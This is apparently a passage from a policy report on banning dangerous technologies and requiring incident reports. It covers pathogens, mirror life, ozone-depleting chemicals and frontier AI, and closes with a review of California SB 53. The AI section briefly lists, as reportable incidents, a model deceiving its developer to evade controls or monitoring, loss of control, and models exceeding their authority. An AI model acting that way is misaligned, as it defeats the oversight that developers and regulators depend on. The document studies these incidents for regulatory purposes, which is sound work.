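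The case for a permanent ban also assumes that no amount of care would make the activity safe. If accidents come from carelessness, a rule requiring care is enough. Bans can be easier to enforce than safety rules, because an inspector who finds a factory making a forbidden chemical doesn't have to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

Opponents reply that a ban gives up benefits nobody can foresee. Baum and Wilson list insulin and the hepatitis B vaccine among the products of bioengineering, and a permanent ban in 1974 would have prevented anyone from making either that way. Opponents also fear that a ban will push work into secrecy, that its wording will cover harmless research, and that those who ignore it will gain an advantage over those who obey. Each of these has happened at least once, though not in every case.

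### Seven months without certain experiments

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

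Nobody inspected laboratories, but no breach is known. The field was small, its members knew roughly what their rivals were working on, and most of them depended on a few funding agencies. They also knew a meeting was coming. In February 1975, about 140 people gathered at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it because the feared disasters never came. He had a fair point that the danger was overestimated, but that is a weak argument against the moratorium, since scientists did not know in 1974 whether the disasters would happen. The delay was short, and engineered insulin still reached patients in 1982.

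### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore depends on purpose, which an inspector cannot see because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's first signatories. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly worked on weapons, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Baum and Wilson mention its effort to engineer a highly virulent anthrax that antibiotics could not treat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western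 governments could not prove otherwise. The truth emerged only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system, because negotiations on one collapsed in 2001. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) puts the convention's support unit at three people. The organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million.

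Inspectors would have made cheating harder, but probably not impossible. By 2023, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. But Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, hid part of its arsenal and used sarin again in 2017.

The Soviet case supports the fear that honest states will disarm while others cheat, but it isn't clear what the Soviet Union gained by cheating. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed biological ones too. The Soviet program killed Soviet citizens in an accident at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union never used its arsenal to win a war or, as far as anyone knows, a concession, because it could not threaten other states with a weapon it was keeping secret.

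### Chemicals that show up in the air

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. As the scientific findings grew more alarming and substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out and in 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1996.

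The treaty's adjustment procedure made this fairly quick. If countries cannot agree by consensus on a faster schedule for a listed chemical, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote. That majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new schedule then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without having to be ratified. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but a country that wants to block one knows it could be outvoted.

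The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so that a non-member could not take over the market. Every country eventually joined. The parties have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

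Some factories violated the ban on CFCs. Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions of CFC-11 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell sharply within about two years. Scientists detected the increase from air samples. Official reports alone would not have exposed the factories, because every country had reported almost no production.

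The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of a ban that worked, but the chemicals it covered were in some ways easy to ban. Industry had substitutes within a few years, and exemptions covered the remaining needs, such as asthma inhalers. Even so, one family of substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to limit those too.

### A ban that one scientist broke

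Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with such an embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions. Chinese guidelines had forbidden it since 2003 but set no clear penalty.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. The main check on him was ethical review at a hospital, and a court later found that he had forged the review documents. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none stopped him. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a sentence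 of up to seven years.

The ban has held fairly well, with one known breach and no further known births since then. It helps that few people lose much by obeying, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. More people could lose out by obeying if editing became safe enough to sell as an enhancement. In May 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an American start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million for work on embryo editing.

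### Refusing to pay for dangerous research

The gain-of-function research that worries regulators makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It wanted time to write a policy for reviewing such experiments.

According to *The New York Times*, the pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them. In 2016, officials decided that the pause did not cover the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance's NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. They did require EcoHealth to report any altered virus that grew much better than the original. In 2021, the NIH said that mice given one altered virus had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported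 this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. According to the NIH, the viruses in that work were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and sent the riskiest proposals to a review panel instead. Reason (2025) reports that critics have long said neither the pause nor the policies of 2017 and 2024 restricted the most dangerous experiments. The exemptions support their claim about the pause. It did meet its own condition for ending, but this took three years, compared with seven months for the moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

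President Trump's order of May 2025 cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", including China, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency was terminating or suspending projects that June. The policy was due within 120 days of the order but took more than 14 months. In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) finally prohibited federal funding for any research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious damage to society. The outcomes are:

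1. making an agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a host population more susceptible;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

If research only might lead to one of these, a single national panel must review it before it is funded. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Violators can lose their grants immediately and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A laboratory that receives $2 million a year in federal grants would lose $10 million over five years without them, so a one-in-four chance of discovery means an expected loss of $2.5 million. Companies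 that take no federal money have less to lose, because the policy only encourages them to follow equivalent procedures. Failing to do so may still count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts. According to a footnote, stopping all American work of this kind will require new legislation.

The seven outcomes, read literally, cover much of ordinary microbiology. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, and this changes which hosts the virus can infect. The policy bans such work only if the outcome "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and under another footnote officials must weigh the benefits for medicine against the danger. Reviewers will therefore have to exercise the same judgement as under a permit system, even though the policy is labelled a prohibition.

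ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that such broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, is also uneasy, saying in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

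Supporters of the policy think less would be lost. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist, welcomes it because it covers experiments like the ones that adapted bird flu to spread between ferrets (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). He also argues that this research has not delivered what its defenders promised, since nobody used it to predict COVID-19 (Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*). He is right that prediction has been a disappointment, but that weakens the case for the ferret experiments much more than the case for mouse-adapted viruses, which vaccine developers use. A narrower list of covered experiments would have restricted less of the useful research.

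Agencies were due to issue their guidance by mid-November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review boards. The wording of that guidance will probably matter more than the policy.

### Why some of these bans held

The bans that held were not the ones with the most legal force. The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments held completely, though it had no legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, but the Soviet Union, its largest violator, ignored it for two decades.

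Whether a ban holds seems to depend more on whether outsiders can notice a breach. CFCs can be detected in the air over other countries, and recombinant-DNA researchers heard about one another's work, but nobody outside Biopreparat could see what it was doing. He Jiankui kept his work secret only until he wanted credit for it. That desire can help expose scientists who break a ban, but it can't be expected to expose an army.

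Whether a ban holds also depends on how much people give up by obeying it. CFC makers could sell something else, biologists lost seven months, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease had another option. A ban on something with no substitute would face much more pressure, and none of these bans was tested that way. Their success may show only that bans can hold when people give up little by obeying.

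A ban is more likely to hold if it clearly defines what it prohibits, especially if the definition refers to something an inspector can measure, such as a chemical, rather than what someone intends to do with it. A credible way to change the rules also helps. Biologists knew in 1974 that the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments would come up for discussion within months, and the Montreal Protocol's members could tighten its schedules without negotiating a new treaty.

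It is easier to restrain a few people than many. If 50 laboratories could make something dangerous and each had a 1 percent chance per year of breaking the ban, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be above 99 percent. With five laboratories, it would be about 40 percent. A ban is therefore most likely to work if governments adopt it before many people can break it.

### Mirror life

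Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists can already make some mirror molecules.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., December 2024) argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, so mirror bacteria might escape all of them. They could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop them. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. Some of the signatories had a professional interest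 in the opposite conclusion. Kate Adamala, for example, had worked toward making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

The group wanted to bar research aimed at creating mirror organisms, even with built-in biological safeguards, until compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that they would allow work on mirror molecules. These molecules can make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

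The danger is uncertain. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, since most nutrients have the wrong handedness. However, some useful nutrients have no handedness, and a photosynthetic mirror bacterium could live on light and carbon dioxide. British government advisers have pointed out that mirror molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect normal cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Nobody can settle this by experiment without making the organism, or something close to it. But the benefits of a whole mirror organism are modest, because chemists can make its most promising molecules in other ways, so the case for a ban does not require much confidence in the worst predictions.

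Even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, prominent defenders of gain-of-function research, concluded in June 2026 that nobody should produce mirror organisms. They applied their usual test of benefits and risks, and Wain-Hobson recounts their conclusion with some surprise.

Deciding where the forbidden research begins is harder. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to identify which studies to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the machine that builds proteins in a cell, could make long mirror proteins cheaply for medicine, but it would also be one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to make. A ban on research "with the goal" of making mirror bacteria would still allow ribosome research done for medicine, which would leave someone else with a shorter path to the organism. A ban on the ribosome itself would be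 easier to enforce but would give up useful drugs.

A footnote in the July 2026 funding policy already covers mirror organisms, but the policy does not reach private laboratories or other countries. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States pursue legislation and treaties at the same time, since both take years. It also recommends that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. This resembles the American decision on biological weapons in 1969. Both are sensible because a germ that would spread back to the country that released it gives a rival little advantage worth matching.

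Enforcement would depend partly on suppliers. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for screening DNA and RNA orders and for global rules. Detection is less advanced. Researchers in Britain have proposed identifying mirror organisms by how they would twist light, but Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* reports that they have run no tests.

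Mirror life is in most respects a good candidate for a ban. No industry depends on it, and few laboratories are close to creating it. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that it was at least a decade away. A determined government could still hide the work, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

### Some uses of AI, or the most powerful systems altogether

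The European Union's AI Act bans particular uses of AI and leaves the underlying systems legal. The eight bans originally listed in Article 5 have been in force since February 2025. For example, companies may not scrape faces from the internet to build recognition databases, score people for their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to identify people in public only in a few situations, such as searching for a kidnapped person. National authorities can fine violators up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

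Bans on particular uses cost developers little, because they can sell the same system for other purposes. But these bans can be hard to enforce against foreign companies. In 2024, the Dutch privacy regulator used an older law to fine Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for scraping billions of images of faces. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU. More importantly, a ban on uses does nothing about a system that is dangerous before anyone uses it, which is the main fear about very advanced AI.

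In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. An earlier letter from the institute, in March 2023, had asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but none paused.

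On paper, the 2025 proposal is a moratorium with two exit conditions, but neither is very definite. Somebody would have to decide when scientists agree and how much public support is enough, and a company that dislikes the decision will dispute it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy.

Some supporters of a ban have proposed how one would work. Aguirre would enforce the computation limits in his licensing scheme partly through security features in chips, and would encourage "Tool AI", which would be powerful but narrower or under closer human control. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, published a stricter draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and require owners to move any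 cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into registered facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries that joined.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s might do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could secretly break that limit on such a small cluster in a reasonable time. But if better methods reduced the computation needed by 2.5 times a year, the figure Aguirre cites for image recognition, then after three years the same cluster could match what a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves today in about four months. The draft would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training. That ban would be much harder to enforce, since the research is mostly ideas and code, and it would affect many people who have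 no interest in superintelligence.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models this problem. As the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls, more people find it worth acquiring, until enforcement may become too burdensome for governments to sustain. A ban might still give researchers years to learn how to control such systems. As with the five-year moratorium above, whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how well they use the time.

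This ban would require people to give up far more than any ban that has held. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in advanced AI, governments want it for their armies, and it may help cure diseases. Tool AI could preserve some of that value, but nobody knows how much. A ban would also give great power to whoever enforces it, and a government that kept the largest computers for itself could be tempted to build what it had forbidden to everyone else.

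The largest AI training runs need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they are easier to find than a germ laboratory. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. It could start more modestly, as the Montreal Protocol did, with a loose limit that members could tighten as evidence accumulates, although the Protocol's members already agreed on what the chemicals did.

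In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject both racing ahead and slowing down. They want the United States to make itself and its AI industry resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops. This strategy has the considerable advantage of needing no agreement with a rival. But it mainly protects a country against hostile uses of AI by others, and it would do much less about a system that its own developers could not control.

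## What can a regulator learn from compulsory reports?

Scientists discovered from traces of the gas in air samples that factories were breaking the CFC ban. Work on viruses, nanomaterials or AI rarely leaves such traces, so a regulator learns about it mainly from the people who do it. A reporting requirement obliges them to tell the regulator what they know. It is the mildest of the seven tools, since it forbids nothing, but several of the others depend on it. For example, a regulator has to know that a laboratory exists before it can inspect it.

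### Four kinds of report

A regulator can learn from a report that an activity exists, what the results of a developer's tests were, that an accident happened, or that one nearly happened. The table gives an example of each.

| Subject | Example | Who reports | How fast | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | French nanomaterials register | Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year | Once a year | The French government | Annual totals |
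| Test results | California's SB 53, on the risks of AI models in internal use | Large AI developers | Normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing from these reports |
| Accident | US rules on dangerous pathogens | Any laboratory that has the pathogen | Immediately, with a full form within seven days | Federal Select Agent Program | Annual totals |
| Near miss | US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Within ten days, to qualify for protection from penalties | The space agency NASA | Accounts without names |

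The seven-day limit comes from the pathogen regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes the three-month schedule. Near misses are the hardest events to make people report, because often nobody else knows about them. The American aviation scheme is voluntary and relies on incentives.

### What one company cannot see

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told TWA. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

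A regulator who receives reports from every company can spot a rare danger sooner than a single company can. Suppose the same fault causes an average of one near miss every 20 years at each of ten companies. One company would wait an average of 60 years to see three near misses, while a regulator who receives reports from all ten would wait six.

Near misses give useful warning only if they are much more common than disasters. If half of them turned into disasters, a regulator would have little time to learn from them. If one in a hundred does, there is a 74 percent chance that the first 30 will pass without a disaster. But if companies report only a tenth of their near misses, the regulator will have heard about three of those 30.

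Reports can also help a regulator choose a stronger tool. If most near misses involve the same component, a technical restriction on that component may be enough, whereas a permit requirement makes more sense if they all have different causes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes this case for California's AI law, which requires companies to produce evidence for later decisions. This is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, provided somebody checks the evidence and the later decisions are actually made.

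### Asking about nanomaterials, then requiring answers

In January 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to tell it about their nanomaterials. The basic part of the programme asked for information they already had, and an in-depth part asked them to help pay for new tests. The agency directly approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials by December, and four companies had joined the in-depth part. Most submissions explained what a material was for and how workers handled it, but very few included studies of whether it was poisonous or what happened to it in the environment.

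The EPA also compared the submissions with two existing databases. Across all three sources, it found 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The programme had received submissions on 28 of them, but the submissions indicated commercial production for only 15. The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) counted individual materials instead, since one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. EDF's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* reports that the programme covered less than 10 percent of more than 1,000 materials. The EPA's description of the programme as successful was too favourable, but the agency admitted that many gaps remained and said it was considering using its legal powers to fill them.

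A compulsory rule followed in 2017, requiring manufacturers and processors to report each distinct form of a nanomaterial once, including its structure, volume, uses and known effects. Companies with annual sales below $11 million were exempt. The rule, as published in the eCFR (the official online collection of federal regulations), requires only information that a company knows or can reasonably find out. A company that has never tested a material for toxicity can therefore comply fully without telling the regulator anything about its toxicity.

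France has required annual declarations of nanoparticle substances since 2013. The first round showed that companies had made or imported about 500,000 tonnes in 2012, a figure no voluntary scheme had come close to producing. But when the French health and safety agency ANSES evaluated the register in 2020, it found much of the information about the particles too poor to assess risk. Compulsory reporting gets more companies to answer, which matters a good deal when the regulator does not know who is using a technology. To find out whether the technology is dangerous, the regulator has to require tests as well.

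### Accidents with dangerous pathogens

American laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of about 70 dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Releases include escapes from containment equipment and exposures of workers, such as a bite from an infected animal.

HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments that run the programme, received 83 reports between February 2003 and December 2006, or about 21 a year. In 2018 there were 201, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2022). In 2024 there were 282, made up of 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts.

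The 13-fold rise in reports is more likely to have come from laboratories becoming much more willing to report accidents than from their becoming 13 times as dangerous, especially as the number of registered facilities has mostly fallen since 2015. The totals alone cannot settle this, because they depend on both how often accidents happen and how willing people are to admit them.

In the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024, 190 of the 273 releases came from laboratories that were not registered to keep select agents. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories. Many of these laboratories were presumably in hospitals or diagnostic centers that handled a patient's sample on an open bench and only later found out what was in it. A single hospital might see this happen once in a decade and think it was bad luck,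 but a regulator with the national figures can infer that better precautions with unidentified samples would probably prevent many exposures.

None of the releases in 2024 made anyone ill, and this finding is fairly reliable because illness from a rare pathogen is hard to hide. Of the nine losses, one involved material that the laboratory later found, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping. The number of exposures is much less certain, because a worker who pricks a finger while working alone may not tell anyone. Members of the public can report concerns confidentially to government inspectors, but the inspectors' offices have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

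### Why pilots admit their mistakes

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their errors, but they did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's analysts read each report, call the writer if something is unclear, remove the names and warn the industry about urgent dangers. If the FAA later learns about a violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

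The scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Regulators can learn from them what can go wrong, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how often it does, since a pilot who expects a penalty has an extra reason to file one. Nobody has run a controlled study of whether the scheme prevents crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the scheme contributed.

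There is better evidence that protection makes people report. In 2001, Denmark made incident reporting compulsory in aviation, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before, and reports of aircraft getting too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50 (Nørbjerg, 2003, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*). The number of these incidents had presumably not tripled in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving most of them unreported.

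The European Union later extended this approach. Aviation staff there must report specified incidents, including near collisions, within 72 hours, and employers may not punish honest mistakes. Near-miss reporting can therefore be compulsory, but its success still depends on trust.

### Did publicity cut pollution?

The United States created the Toxics Release Inventory by law in response to a 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Since 1987, factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. Reported releases of chemicals that were listed for the whole period fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999, although the law did not require factories to reduce them.

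*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Those companies may simply have had more easy cuts to make, but the result fits the idea that embarrassment can change behaviour.

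Compulsory reports can be inaccurate because factories mostly estimate their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reported figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops in the readings. They also found a suspicious pattern in the digits reported for lead and nitric acid.

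Some of the decline in reported releases came from factories that no longer had to report. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical may have to report its releases, while a plant that uses 9,900 pounds does not. If the first plant cuts its use by 2 percent, its recorded releases can drop to zero. Lori Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts.

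The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than its figures suggest. A study of drinking water gives stronger evidence that publicity works, because its measure of success was harder to manipulate. Water suppliers in Massachusetts had to send customers an annual report on contamination, and the larger ones had to mail it to every household. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found that mailing the reports cut violations of water standards by 30 to 44 percent.

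### Reporting duties for AI

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It addresses risks of disasters that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved a model in internal use.

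The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

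Only the last of these can be a near miss. This definition would not require a developer to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone. That is a serious weakness in a law about catastrophes, because near misses are what the regulator most needs to hear about.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must produce an annual summary without company names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These reports can therefore do little to improve developers' behaviour through publicity, although developers must separately publish information about their safety practices.

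New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". For developers that follow a voluntary code of practice, this means reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including a separate duty to report incidents.

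Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor can estimate how much a company leaves out of its reports. Suppose an auditor searches a sample of a company's logs and finds 40 reportable incidents, of which the company reported ten. If the sample is typical, the company reports about a quarter of its incidents, so 50 reports in a year would imply about 200 incidents. The estimate will be too low if the company never logged some incidents.

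Auditors aren't much use unless they are independent, and a company that hires its own can choose a lenient one. Anthropic has proposed that California pay assessors from a common fund managed by the state. OpenAI wants one review of whether a model is safe and a separate, annual review of whether the company has followed its own rules. Both companies support reports on models that get around safeguards or exceed their authority, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). OpenAI had earlier asked the state to also require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). These changes would fill much of the gap in California's definition.

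### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI notified Australia of unauthorised access that had happened in June and that the company had discovered in August.

Most of the delay may have come before the discovery. At least one month, and possibly as many as three, passed between the access and the discovery. OpenAI then took between ten and 40 days to give notice, depending on when in August it found out. It would have met a 15-day deadline if it found out on or after 26 August, but would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline on any date in August, assuming that it recognised the incident as reportable when it discovered it. Neither deadline would have helped in June or July, because both start only once the company knows about the incident. A duty to monitor would have addressed that part of the delay.

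It is also unclear whether these laws would have required a report. Unauthorised access to somebody else's computers does not by itself meet any of California's four definitions. A report to an office in California or Brussels also might not have reached Australia.

In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An AI agent can reach computers in another country faster than radiation can spread there, so a similar agreement for AI would make sense.

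### Getting reports that are honest and useful

A company may have a financial reason to hide an incident. Suppose that reporting it would cost the company $5 million in investigations and lost business. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a company that cared only about those sums would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. A regulator should therefore not rely on penalties alone, although companies do have other reasons to be honest, since customers may forgive an accident more readily than a cover-up.

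Limited immunity reduces the punishment people risk by reporting honestly, and aviation shows how to limit it. The immunity should cover prompt reports of honest mistakes, but it should not excuse deliberate violations or remove the duty to fix the problem. This is harder to apply to AI because pilots report personally, while AI laws usually require the company to report. An engineer may want to report something that the company would prefer to keep quiet. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the relevant risks, so a programmer who happens to discover a problem may not be covered.

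Trade secrets are a real concern but rarely a good reason to keep information from the regulator. In the voluntary nanomaterials programme, companies could mark information as confidential. The EPA still saw that information, and it published edited copies of submissions when companies supplied them. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that the public saw too little. A regulator can address that complaint by making companies justify each claim of secrecy.

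Publishing a full account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could also help the next attacker, and a central file of such accounts would be a valuable target for theft. Software companies often reduce the first risk by fixing a flaw before anyone publishes the details. SB 53 restricts reports about internal models to officials with a specific need to know, and lets the state leave dangerous details out of its annual summary. But other developers may need those details to fix the same flaw. The regulator could send them a private warning, as NASA does for urgent hazards, without waiting for the annual report.

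A regulator also needs enough staff to read the reports. If AI developers and users sent in as many as American aviation does, and each took two hours to review, the work would occupy about 110 people full time, three times the size of the European Commission's entire AI evaluation unit in the summer of 2026. Carl Macrae argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that health services had copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but done too little to investigate them. California's office must review every report from a developer, but the law does not require it to investigate or respond.

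Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California still has to make. A simple approach would be to investigate every report that involves a loss of control or a failed safeguard, and a random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether the sorting was missing anything important. It would also give companies a reason to describe minor incidents accurately, since they could not tell which ones an investigator would examine.

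## Do laboratory safety rules prevent escapes?

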